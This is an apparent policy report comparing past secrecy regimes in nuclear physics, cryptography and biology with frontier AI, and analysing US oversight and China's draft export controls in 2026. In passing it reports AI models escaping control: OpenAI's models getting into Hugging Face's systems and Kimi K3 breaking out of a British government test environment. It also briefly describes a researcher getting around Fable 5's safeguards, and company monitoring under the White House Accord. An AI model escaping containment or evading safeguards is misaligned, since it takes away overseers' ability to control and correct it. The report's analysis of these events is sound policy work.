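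This case is a good model of temporary secrecy. The researchers withheld one item for a stated reason, and other scientists could test whether that reason still applied. AI developers rarely set a testable condition for release. When OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 in 2019, it could watch for misuse, but it had no equivalent of an antitoxin to show that the model had become safe to release.

### From reviewing papers to withholding money

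American policy since 2012 has dealt mainly with research the government funds. A March 2012 policy required federal agencies to review their projects involving a short list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and a 2014 policy gave universities a role in the reviews. Later in 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for some *gain-of-function* research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when a new review system for the riskiest projects was ready.

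A broader policy followed in 2024, and NIH (2025) planned to apply it from 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to replace it. In June, NIH (2025) announced that it would end or suspend support for projects under the order. According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026), on the Chinese site Huxiu, about 40 projects were still suspended in September 2026, roughly half of them on tuberculosis.

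The replacement policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July, more than a year after the order. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which it defines by seven outcomes (such as making a pathogen spread more easily) combined with the prospect of serious harm to society. Borderline projects need a recommendation from a new independent review body, which should normally take at most 90 days. Researchers or institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

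Its language on publication is much milder. Journals "should consider" setting up review procedures, and editors "could consider" stricter scrutiny of worrying manuscripts. But a funder can approve a project on the condition that the researchers warn publishers before submitting a paper. Institutions must also avoid releasing information that compromises national security, which is vague enough that a cautious university lawyer could withhold a lot.

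Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the policy and reads it as banning experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. If he is right, the government will no longer pay for work that its own advisers voted to publish in 2012. But the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter rules, told reporters that the policy might prove too lax or too strict in practice. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that some supporters of regulation worried about its vague wording. The policy also gives two different deadlines for agencies' guidance, 120 days in one place and 180 in another. The work paused in 2025 will stay paused until NIH sets its own requirements, according to UCSF's *NIH Announces U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*.

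The policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt similar oversight, and it states that stopping privately funded work would require a new law. It also does not cover purely computational research, including designing new biological agents on a computer, unless it involves a foreign entity on a government list. A similar rule for AI would miss almost all frontier AI development, because private companies fund it and the work is computational.

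Officials have also begun to control materials. On 5 November 2026 the US government required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers, which must check their customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences. Screening had previously been voluntary. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, links the rule to fears that AI will make dangerous pathogens easier to create. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, notes that synthesis companies supported binding requirements and that foreign suppliers might adopt them to keep selling to Americans. The rule doesn't cover privately funded buyers, but NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress could extend it to them using existing text.

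Over fifty years, American officials have put more effort into controlling experiments, grants and supplies than into controlling papers. Whittlestone and Ovadya suggested in 2019 that AI might copy part of this approach by assessing risks before research starts, which would reduce the pressure to restrict publication later. They also recognized that this would be difficult, because a biologist usually knows which organism she will study, while an AI researcher often works on a general ability that people could later use for almost anything.

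### When publishing helps defenders

The botulinum researchers' decision depended on whether publication would help doctors more than poisoners. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) developed a general framework for this question in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, and argued that AI researchers had been answering it with ideas from the wrong field.

Shevlane and Dafoe first consider what attackers gain from a paper. Attackers gain little if they would have discovered the finding anyway, or if they can't understand or apply it. Publication therefore matters most for people between these extremes, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone".

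Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people want to misuse a finding. Ten could discover it themselves, and 60 couldn't use it even after reading the paper. Publication makes a difference to the other 30. Releasing working code as well would let perhaps 40 of the 60 use the finding, raising the number of people helped to 70. Releasing model weights also helps people who have the skill to train a model but lack the money.

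Defenders may also have known about the problem already. If they didn't, the value of telling them depends on how many people will then work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how much it costs to put in place everywhere. For software flaws, many people work on fixes, good fixes exist, and they are cheap to distribute. But in 2003, when a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one, the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Publishing nuclear engineering helps defenders even less, because the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build better shelters against a bomb.

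Shevlane and Dafoe placed AI closer to the locks than to software. They cited criminals who had used a speech generator to imitate a chief executive's voice over the phone. The criminals exploited people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, which no software update can fix. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in "a significant fraction of cases". They did not count the other benefits of publication, such as economic growth, so even a net harm to security would not by itself justify secrecy.

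Shevlane and Dafoe exclude an argument researchers often make, that withholding a result is pointless because somebody else will soon publish it. They ask researchers to choose the decision they would want the whole field to make. This is sensible for a conference or a regulator, which can set a rule for many people, but it is open to challenge for a single developer. A developer with no influence over its rivals is in Joliot-Curie's position, and may give up its own benefits by withholding a result without protecting anyone.

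Computer scientists have a longer-standing objection to secrecy. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace it to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. They accept that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack. But designers who rely on secrecy get a false sense of security, and outsiders can't find their mistakes. Today, people who find a flaw usually tell the maker first, and tell the public once the maker has had time to fix it.

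These two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they are mostly about different kinds of secrets. Hall and colleagues' argument is strong when the secret is how a system protects itself, such as the filters that stop a chatbot giving dangerous answers, because letting experts examine those protections can improve them. It is much weaker when the secret is a tool for attacking something else.

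Since 2020, AI has also moved into software security, the field where defenders can use disclosure best. Models can now find flaws in programs, so Shevlane and Dafoe's examples of faked voices and mass-produced text are less representative than they were. This supports giving defenders a head start, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, but not publishing such a model's weights on the first day, because attackers would then have the tool before anyone had repaired the flaws.

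### The three fields compared with AI

| | Nuclear weapons | Cryptography | Biology | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical bottleneck | Uranium or plutonium for every weapon | None beyond a computer | Laboratories, skilled staff and often purchased DNA | Chips and electricity for training, but far fewer to run a finished model |
| Capable actors | Nine states have weapons | A few dozen researchers around 1980, programmers everywhere by 2000 | Many university, company and state laboratories | A few companies at the frontier, but many that can adapt published weights |
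| Commercial demand | Large for power, almost none for weapons | Small until the 1990s, then very large | Large for medicine, small for the riskiest findings | Very large |
| State or private lead | State | State, then universities and companies | Universities and companies, often with public money | Private companies |
| Does publication help defenders more than attackers? | No | Usually | It depends on whether a treatment exists | It depends on the misuse |
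| Can release be undone? | No, but states can still guard the material | No | No, but suppliers can refuse orders | No for papers and weights, yes for API access |

AI resembles nuclear technology in that both require expensive inputs that governments can control. But once a model is trained, copying its weights costs almost nothing, while each new bomb needs more uranium or plutonium. Controlling chips can therefore limit who builds the next model, but it does little about a model that is already public.

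AI looks more like cryptography in that it is easy to copy and in strong demand from ordinary businesses. Chinese open-weight models now fill the role of foreign encryption products in the 1990s, since American customers can switch to them if Washington makes domestic models hard to get. However, nobody can rediscover a frontier model with hardly any equipment, as a few academics could with public-key cryptography. Encryption is also mainly defensive, so a government that relaxed controls on it lost some intelligence but gained safer banks and shops. The trade-off would be worse for a model that was better at attack than at defence.

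Biology's case-by-case review resembles what AI developers already do when they withhold a particular ability and release the rest. Reviewers in biology have an easier job, though, because they usually examine one finding about one organism, and an advisory board can ask a journal to wait. An AI model has thousands of uses, some of which its developer discovers only after release, and a company can publish it without asking any editor. Biology's funders also have leverage that no AI reviewer has. A board like the American one would probably persuade university researchers to hold back a result, but a company with billions of dollars at stake could ignore it unless the law gave its advice some force.

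### Memorable cases

The three histories are a biased sample. Analysts tend to choose them because they are famous, and they are famous partly because people fought over secrecy in them. Little is written about technologies whose control caused no dispute, or that nobody thought of controlling. Successful secrets are also missing, because historians can't study what was never disclosed. They can discuss GCHQ's invention of public-key cryptography only because GCHQ eventually announced it, and thousands of American inventions are still under secrecy orders that outsiders can't examine. The three histories also draw heavily on American conduct.

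A fairer test would list every technology that had military uses in, say, 1950 and follow each one, whatever happened to it. Without such a test, it helps to look at technologies that became more open.

The American military built the Global Positioning System (GPS) for its own forces. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, President Reagan promised to let civilian aircraft use it. The military still deliberately degraded the civilian signal, limiting its accuracy to about 100 metres. President Clinton ended the practice in May 2000. By then civilian services, including one run by the US Coast Guard, were broadcasting corrections that removed much of the error.

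Satellite imagery followed a similar path. The United States kept the pictures from its early spy satellites secret for decades. After French and Russian suppliers began selling images abroad, a 1992 law and a 1994 presidential decision allowed American companies to sell much sharper pictures under government licences. In 1999 one of these companies launched Ikonos, a satellite that could photograph objects about a metre across.

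These examples count against the idea that a technology with military value must become more secret over time. They are less encouraging for people who want open weights, because the government moved from classified work to something like API licensing. GPS users receive a signal and buyers of satellite images receive pictures, but the operator keeps the satellites and can still turn off the service or reserve a better version for the armed forces.

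### What each history predicts

If AI follows nuclear physics, governments will control the scarce inputs first and the knowledge later. Chip controls alone would be weak evidence for this, because a state might restrict chips and leave research free. A law that made AI findings secret, even when a private researcher discovered them without government money or data, would be much stronger evidence, especially if it outlasted the original alarm.

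The history of cryptography suggests that restrictions on American models will last only until they cost American companies too many sales to foreign competitors. The precedent fits well if officials lift a restriction after foreign models have caught up and American companies have lost sales. If they lift it while American models are still far ahead, something else must explain the change, such as better safeguards.

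If AI follows the biological precedent, most research and most models will stay available, and developers or reviewers will hold back a few dangerous abilities until defences improve. A restriction lifted for the reason given when it was imposed would be strong evidence for this prediction. For example, a developer might say it will release a model's hacking ability once software makers have repaired the flaws the model found, and then do so. The prediction would fail if restrictions kept spreading to harmless information, or if an open-weight model with a withheld ability appeared before the defences were ready.

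More than one of these predictions could come true, because they apply to different things. Training depends on scarce hardware, as a bomb depends on uranium. Published weights spread as easily as encryption software. A reviewer can separately assess a dangerous ability inside a private model.

The three histories explain little of what leading AI developers have done since 2023. Physicists and biologists mostly wanted to publish, and software companies wanted to sell encryption abroad, so governments and cautious colleagues had to restrain them. OpenAI stopped describing its methods without any such pressure, citing competition as one reason. An industry such as chipmaking is a better precedent for that kind of secrecy, because its companies have long sold their products to almost anyone while keeping the manufacturing process secret.

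## United States government involvement in frontier AI and its legal limits

By December 2026 American officials were much more involved in frontier AI than when OpenAI stopped describing its methods in 2023. They tested unreleased models and agreed deadlines with the companies, but nearly all of this depended on the companies' consent. The main exception came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department required a licence for two of Anthropic's models, then withdrew the requirement 18 days later.

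| Date in 2026 | Measure | Does it bind developers? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive order on testing frontier models | No |
| 12 June | Export-control letter to Anthropic | Yes, until 30 June |
| By early August | Framework for testing models before release | No |
| 29 September | White House Accord on internal controls and audits | No |
| 4 October | Super Intelligence Force | No, it coordinates and recommends |
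| 13 October | Justice Department task force | Not by itself, but it coordinates enforcement of existing laws |
| 3 December | Deadlines for carrying out the Accord | No |

### The June executive order

On 2 June President Trump signed an order inviting developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about hacking. It directs agencies to build a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities", and the director of the NSA then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

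A developer can ask officials whether a model it is still building meets that threshold. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The public might wait considerably longer than 30 days, because this first release is limited.

A May draft would have allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump called off an earlier signing because he didn't want to slow innovation.

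The order states that nothing in its section on testing authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits how officials can use the order, but it doesn't take away powers they already have under other laws. Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic.

Officials finished the detailed testing framework by the beginning of August and kept it confidential. It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders didn't know what standards the government was asking companies to meet. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say whether a company took part. The public learned from Sam Altman that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review, a process he called "productive".

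The government has good reasons to keep the test questions secret. Developers could train their models to do well or badly on questions they had seen, and some questions might help attackers. Neither reason explains why the government also hides the rules of the scheme. Under the current arrangement, officials learn more about what new models can do, but the public doesn't.

The law firm Skadden wrote in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) that the voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. That seems right, because a government that already has a threshold, a test and examiners would only have to add a legal requirement to turn testing into licensing.

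### The order against Anthropic

On the evening of 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter banning foreign users, which led the company to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the ban covered even its own foreign employees. An American official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

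The alarm began when an Amazon researcher found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive told officials about it, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Anthropic said the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said that in the demonstration it reviewed, the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that rival models could also find.

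Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger. But the letter did not explain the government's concern in any detail, so outsiders could not judge whether the company was right.

The government lifted the restrictions in two stages. On 26 June it let listed American companies and agencies, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5. On 30 June it withdrew the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said officials had spent two weeks making sure the model had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026, in Fortune). According to DW, Germany's international broadcaster, Anthropic had agreed to conditions that included actively looking for security risks and dealing with them.

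Lutnick said in an announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, that his department had evaluated the risk of the models being diverted. He withdrew the controls but did not give up the claimed power to impose them, so the department could send a similar letter to another company.

Earlier in the year, Anthropic had also clashed with the Department of War over military uses of its models. Anthropic didn't connect the two disputes in its statement about the June order, and the specific warning officials had received about Fable 5 could explain the order by itself.

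The order probably put more pressure on developers to take part in the voluntary scheme. Anthropic had worked with the American and British governments to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but this did not prevent the shutdown. Other developers could conclude that cooperation is pointless, or that they need to cooperate more closely. Later that month, OpenAI agreed to hold back GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It may have been willing to do so anyway, but the government had just shut down a rival's best product, which probably made the request more persuasive.

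### The Accord and two task forces

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight: systems to monitor their models during training and use, teams to check that monitoring, outside auditors, and independent committees within or alongside their boards, according to Report's *AI firms to establish independent committees for safety oversight* (2026). The monitoring would focus particularly on cyber, biological and chemical threats.

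CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines that officials and the companies set on 3 December for some of this work. By 31 December each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor, and to announce how it will stop its models getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and "will aim" for its board committee to meet and review compliance.

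These promises are more specific than those in the September document, and outsiders will at least see whether a company has announced its controls on time. But the companies choose and pay their own auditors. Companies do the same for financial audits, where the law sets the auditors' duties and punishes those who neglect them. The Accord has no such law behind it, though it allows for its measures to become legislation later.

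The Super Intelligence Force, announced on 4 October, reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, and the head of the federal personnel office. Trump said its purpose was to make sure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

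The Force has 120 days to study AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what role the federal government should play in regulating it, according to *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), from the conservative site RedState. If the 120 days began with the announcement, they end on 1 February 2027, the day after the Accord's second set of deadlines.

At its first meeting, the Force asked the president's science advisers to examine three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and control of the models themselves. These go well beyond the June order, whose classified test covers only cyber abilities, so the Force may recommend wider testing. But Clayton leads a body whose stated purpose is to keep America ahead, so he is unlikely to advocate rules that would slow American companies much.

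The Justice Department set up its own task force in a memorandum dated 13 October and made public on 5 November. The task force coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI, recommends enforcement priorities and deals with the Super Intelligence Force. It can ask federal prosecutors to notify it before they open an investigation or bring charges. The National Law Review says that the memorandum doesn't appear to require the task force's approval, but that notification tends to slow investigations and gives companies' lawyers another office to approach.

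The Justice Department can prosecute people who use AI to commit crimes and companies that break existing laws. This long-standing power is binding, but it doesn't let prosecutors decide which models a developer may release.

### Three routes to stronger control

A government that wanted more than promises could extend its export rules, license each release or classify research.

| Route | Legal authority | Where the government could enforce it | First Amendment objection |
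|---|---|---|---|
| Export rules | Existing law probably covers private weights, but its reach over API access is doubtful | When a company sends weights abroad or gives a foreigner access to them | Weaker for private files than for a ban on posting weights online |
| Release licences | Congress would probably have to pass a law | Before a developer trains a model, publishes its weights or opens an API | A licence may be a prior restraint, if models count as speech |
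| Classified research | Congress would have to pass a law for AI like the one for nuclear data | Before publication through a court order, or afterwards through prosecution | Strong, because research papers express ideas |

### Export rules on weights and access

In the June letter, the Commerce Department used its power to tell a single company, privately and in writing, that it now needs a licence to export something. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known use of export-control powers of its kind.

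The letter's legal basis was weak. The Harvard Law Review blog post *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, such as Russia, China and Venezuela. But the letter barred foreign nationals of every country, so people with no link to military intelligence, such as a nurse in Canada, also lost access.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic had exported anything. The law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export to her home country, but only if the company releases technology or source code to her. Fable 5's users see only its answers, never the weights or the code. The department has traditionally classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

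The government's best reply is that, because of distillation, selling answers to a foreign company may amount to transferring the technology. The Harvard post responds with an analogy to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. Companies may show object code to foreigners in the United States without a licence, even though an engineer can, with difficulty, work backwards from it to the source code.

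This answer is good but not conclusive, because distillation may be easier than reconstructing source code. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of copying its models by distillation, and the government could quote those complaints in court.

Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing that access to a model is not a release. The government withdrew the controls a week later, so the court may never rule on that question.

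Export law fits model weights much better, because someone who receives them has the working model. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, to most countries. The Trump administration dropped the rule, which also limited chip exports, in May 2025, saying it had "stifled American innovation".

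According to the Harvard post, the weights rule was rescinded, but Reddie describes its entry on the control list, 4E091, as currently unenforced. If Reddie is right, the department could bring the control back more quickly because it would not have to write a new entry.

The January rule exempted open-weight models, and export law generally does not cover published information. A developer could therefore have avoided the rule by publishing its weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work on published weights if they are applied at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious candidate for such a chokepoint.

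To stop publication itself, the government would have to require permission before anyone posts weights online. That would raise the same free-speech question as the Bernstein and Junger cases about encryption code. Emergency economic powers might not help, because Congress exempted "informational materials" from them, and a model and its answers arguably qualify.

### A licence for each release

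In their legal study, Mark and Scher considered a system in which developers would need approval for their models, as drug companies and aircraft makers do for their products. They concluded that no federal agency has the power to run one. Under the *major questions doctrine*, which the Supreme Court applied to power-station rules in 2022, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political importance. Licensing frontier AI would almost certainly be such a matter.

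A president might try to use the Defense Production Act, which President Biden cited in a 2023 order on AI. But Congress wrote the act to secure supplies for national defence. Mark and Scher think it might let the government require companies to report large training runs, but not let it stop them from releasing a model.

The June order complicates their September 2025 conclusion that the government lacked the authority to restrict API access broadly. With that order, the Commerce Department in effect closed two models. A company that disagrees with such an order may still obey it, because a lawsuit would probably last longer than the restriction and would antagonise the officials who can lift it. The lack of a statute is therefore a serious obstacle to a permanent licensing system, but a much smaller one to a brief intervention against one company.

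The First Amendment objection depends partly on whether model weights are speech. Mark and Scher think weights probably aren't, because they instruct a machine, but that the training algorithms engineers write and discuss probably are. They compare this to how the *Bernstein* judges treated object code, which is weak support because the court later withdrew that opinion.

Vagle, writing in Lawfare in October 2026, is less sure that the First Amendment protects weights, but still wants any licensing system for them to include First Amendment protections. Mark and Scher also recommend assuming a high level of protection. This is sensible, since adding safeguards at the start would burden the government far less than having a court strike down the whole system.

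Mark and Scher list four safeguards that courts expect when a licence restricts speech. The law must set clear standards, the agency must decide promptly, the applicant must be able to go to court, and the government must bear the burden of justifying a refusal. The June letter would do badly on the first, because Anthropic could not tell what standard Fable 5 had failed. The company supported letting the government block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in a statute.

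Courts would also consider what officials test for when licensing a model. If officials test how the model behaves, such as whether it breaks into computers, they would probably need to show only that the rule substantially serves an important interest. If they test whether it will write about a forbidden subject, such as making a pathogen, they may need to show that the rule serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary.

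Mark and Scher expect a well-written rule on biological weapons to pass even this stricter test. They cite a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government stop an aid group from teaching conflict resolution to designated terrorist organisations. The precedent is less helpful than they suggest, because the aid group planned to work directly with those organisations, whereas a developer that publishes weights offers them to everyone and usually doesn't know who will misuse them.

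A licensing agency would also struggle to keep up with AI. By Mark and Scher's figures, a major new rule can spend up to 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days open to public comment and another 90 days in a final review. That is up to eight months, not counting the time to write the rule, and a complicated rule could need 180 days for comments alone. Congress could shorten the process. Rules on military or foreign affairs are already exempt from the comment period, which gives officials a reason to describe AI safety rules as national security measures.

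A domestic licence would also not reach foreign developers or existing copies. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers et al. (2026) ask whether a government could carry out a ban on open-weight models at all.

### Classified AI research

Mark and Scher also consider a law for AI like the Atomic Energy Act, under which nuclear weapons information is "born secret". The government can already classify research that it carries out or pays for, but no comparable law covers findings from AI research that private researchers fund themselves.

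This route has the hardest constitutional problem of the three. A research paper communicates ideas, so an order not to publish it would be a classic prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop the New York Times from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified Defense Department study. The government had to show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage, and labelling the study secret did not meet that standard.

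A court blocked an article about the hydrogen bomb in 1979, but everybody already knew what the bomb could do. When Mark and Scher wrote, the government had no comparable evidence of what AI could do. The escape of OpenAI's models into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 is better evidence than anything available then. But a judge would still want to know how publishing a particular paper would make a disaster likely, and nobody could explain that for most AI research.

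The government could instead let a paper be published and then prosecute its author. It has rarely done this with leaks of nuclear data, partly because a trial may force officials to reveal or confirm more secrets.

Classification would also be poorly targeted, because it would mainly restrict universities and developers that still share their work. The leading companies already keep their best methods secret, so a secrecy law would change relatively little of what they publish. University researchers also have the strongest claim to First Amendment protection, because courts have long protected academic freedom and may give commercial research less protection. A secrecy law might still help against staff who take ideas to a competitor, but companies can often use trade-secret law for that.

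### Laws that require disclosure

Other laws push companies towards more openness. Illinois's SB 315, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act require developers to disclose information about their models or submit to audits. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The European law makes developers of the most capable models test them for serious risks and report serious incidents.

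These laws require a form of capability openness, but none forces a company to publish its weights or training methods. This is almost the opposite of Washington's confidential framework. A developer in New York will have to tell the public how it plans to manage dangerous abilities, while the federal government can test the same model in secret. Forced disclosure also raises First Amendment questions, because the amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. Courts are usually more tolerant of laws that require a company to disclose only plain facts about its products.

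In December 2025 the leaders of Congress's armed services committees left a ban on state AI laws out of the annual defence bill after members of both parties had criticised the idea, according to Mondaq's *Congress Moves Forward With AI Measures In Key Defense Legislation* (2025). The administration has continued to oppose such laws. In January 2026 the attorney general created a unit to challenge them in court, and a new Justice Department task force has taken over its work. If these challenges succeed and Congress passes nothing to replace the state laws, Americans could lose their main legal right to information about frontier models.

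### The degree of control reached

A government can have five roles in AI: customer, tester, licensor, classifier and owner. The American government has settled into the first two, buying AI and testing unreleased models, though only with the developers' agreement. In June 2026 it also acted as a licensor, for one company and 18 days, on legal grounds that no court has endorsed. It classifies its own tests but not the companies' research, and the stake in OpenAI it reportedly discussed was too small to give it control.

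The June order shows that the government can stop a release when it is alarmed enough, but as of December developers generally still didn't need federal permission to launch a model.

The clearest sign of the next step would be a law or general rule requiring every developer above some threshold to get approval before releasing a model. The Super Intelligence Force might recommend one in February 2027. Writing the Accord into law would create a licence only if a bad audit or a refusal to be tested could keep a model off the market. Otherwise, a company could meet the legal audit requirements and still decide for itself when to release a model.

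A second letter like Anthropic's would be weaker evidence, though more significant if a court upheld it. Renewed enforcement of the rule on weights would also be weaker evidence, because it would restrict where companies can send their models without determining whether they can sell access to them in the United States.

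## China's draft export controls on AI models

The January 2025 American rule on exporting model weights exempted open-weight models. In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed a rule that would cover them, although developers would get permission to publish almost automatically. The proposal matters beyond China because many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese developers.

### Why Chinese developers published their weights

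In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. A month later OpenAI launched ChatGPT. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues call these events a double shock, after which Chinese developers hurried to build their own models and soon turned to open weights.

Chinese AI developers were followers, so they had little lead to lose by publishing their models. They gave up revenue but gained trust, brand recognition and users around the world, according to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology. Many also published detailed technical reports, as Brookings' *Competing AI Strategies for the US and China* notes.

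The shortage of chips gave Chinese developers and their government another reason to favor open weights. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* explains that China can't amass hardware as the United States does, so its developers release models and let programmers elsewhere improve them. Open weights may also help Chinese chipmakers reduce developers' dependence on CUDA, the software that ties many of them to Nvidia's chips.

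By summer 2026 Chinese developers had much more to lose, because they had narrowed the gap with the leading American developers. Their models had also become more dangerous. The journalists Ding and Anderson report that Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of a British government test environment, though it didn't attack anyone. In October the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

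Officials also worried about losing whole companies. Manus, a Chinese startup that makes AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), moved to Singapore, and in December 2025 Meta agreed to buy it. The Chinese government reviewed the deal and had it reversed.

Fear of dissidents is a less likely motive. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* argues that officials already feel in control of the Chinese internet, where users must pass several identity checks.

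The Chinese government was considering controls months before it published a draft. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) cites a Reuters report of 7 July that Beijing might restrict exports of AI models, about a month after Washington's order against Anthropic. According to the American think tank CNAS (2026), Reuters also reported that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. The most restrictive option was to bar public release.

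### Announcement 48

On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48, a draft revision of China's catalogue of export-controlled technologies. The consultation notice lists 40 proposed additions: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine.

The catalogue lists technologies as either *prohibited*, which companies may not export, or *restricted*, which they may export only with a government licence. Of the 23 AI entries, the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) counts six that would be prohibited and 17 that would be restricted.

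The prohibited entries include AI that writes malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, agents for highly sensitive settings such as national defence, and models trained on "core data", China's most sensitive class of data. AI that helps people find software flaws would be restricted rather than prohibited, presumably because defenders need it too.

The announcement's registration requirement took effect at once. Anyone exporting a technology on the draft list must first register with the Commerce Ministry, even if the export had already begun. The requirement applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign control, as Manus would have done. Registering an export notifies officials but does not grant a licence. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue with such a requirement, and thinks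 officials want better data before they decide what to license.

The consultation closed on 15 November, and there was no public sign of a final catalogue by early December. *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), posted by the Korean law firm Yulchon on 1 December, still described the scope as undecided. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted two days later, also called the changes a proposal. Law firms sometimes post articles weeks after writing them, so neither article is firm proof that the catalogue was still unfinished. Unless the ministries have finished it, the licensing rules are still only proposed and the registration duty remains in force.

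### Any one of three thresholds

The draft would restrict the "core technologies" of the most capable models, including their weights, source code and architecture. A model qualifies if it took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten in certain abilities at the time of export.

A model needs to meet only one of these thresholds. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, ChinaTalk and Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) all read them this way. The law firms treat training on "important data", a less sensitive class than core data, as a separate ground for control, with exceptions for data that is legally public and, under certain conditions, for models in which important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026)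 could give the impression that a large model qualifies only if its developer also trained it on important data.

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is the same as in the American rule of January 2025. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimates that no released Chinese model had reached it by 20 October 2026. The largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold.

The parameter threshold already covers four models, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. Chinese developers often build models that use only a small part of their parameters for each token, which saves computing. The number of operations in training is roughly

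**C = 6 × N × D**

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in its training text. Take an invented model with 2.4 trillion parameters that uses 100 billion of them at a time and trains on 40 trillion tokens. Its training takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 4 × 10¹³ = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, about a quarter of the first threshold, but the model is well over the second.

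Its developer could have avoided the second threshold by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters. The top-ten test makes the controls harder to avoid because it covers rankings by overall performance, specialised abilities, volume of use, safety or training efficiency, and the draft doesn't say whose rankings matter. A fairly weak model could qualify because it is popular, and a developer might not know whether it needs a licence until the day it wants to publish.

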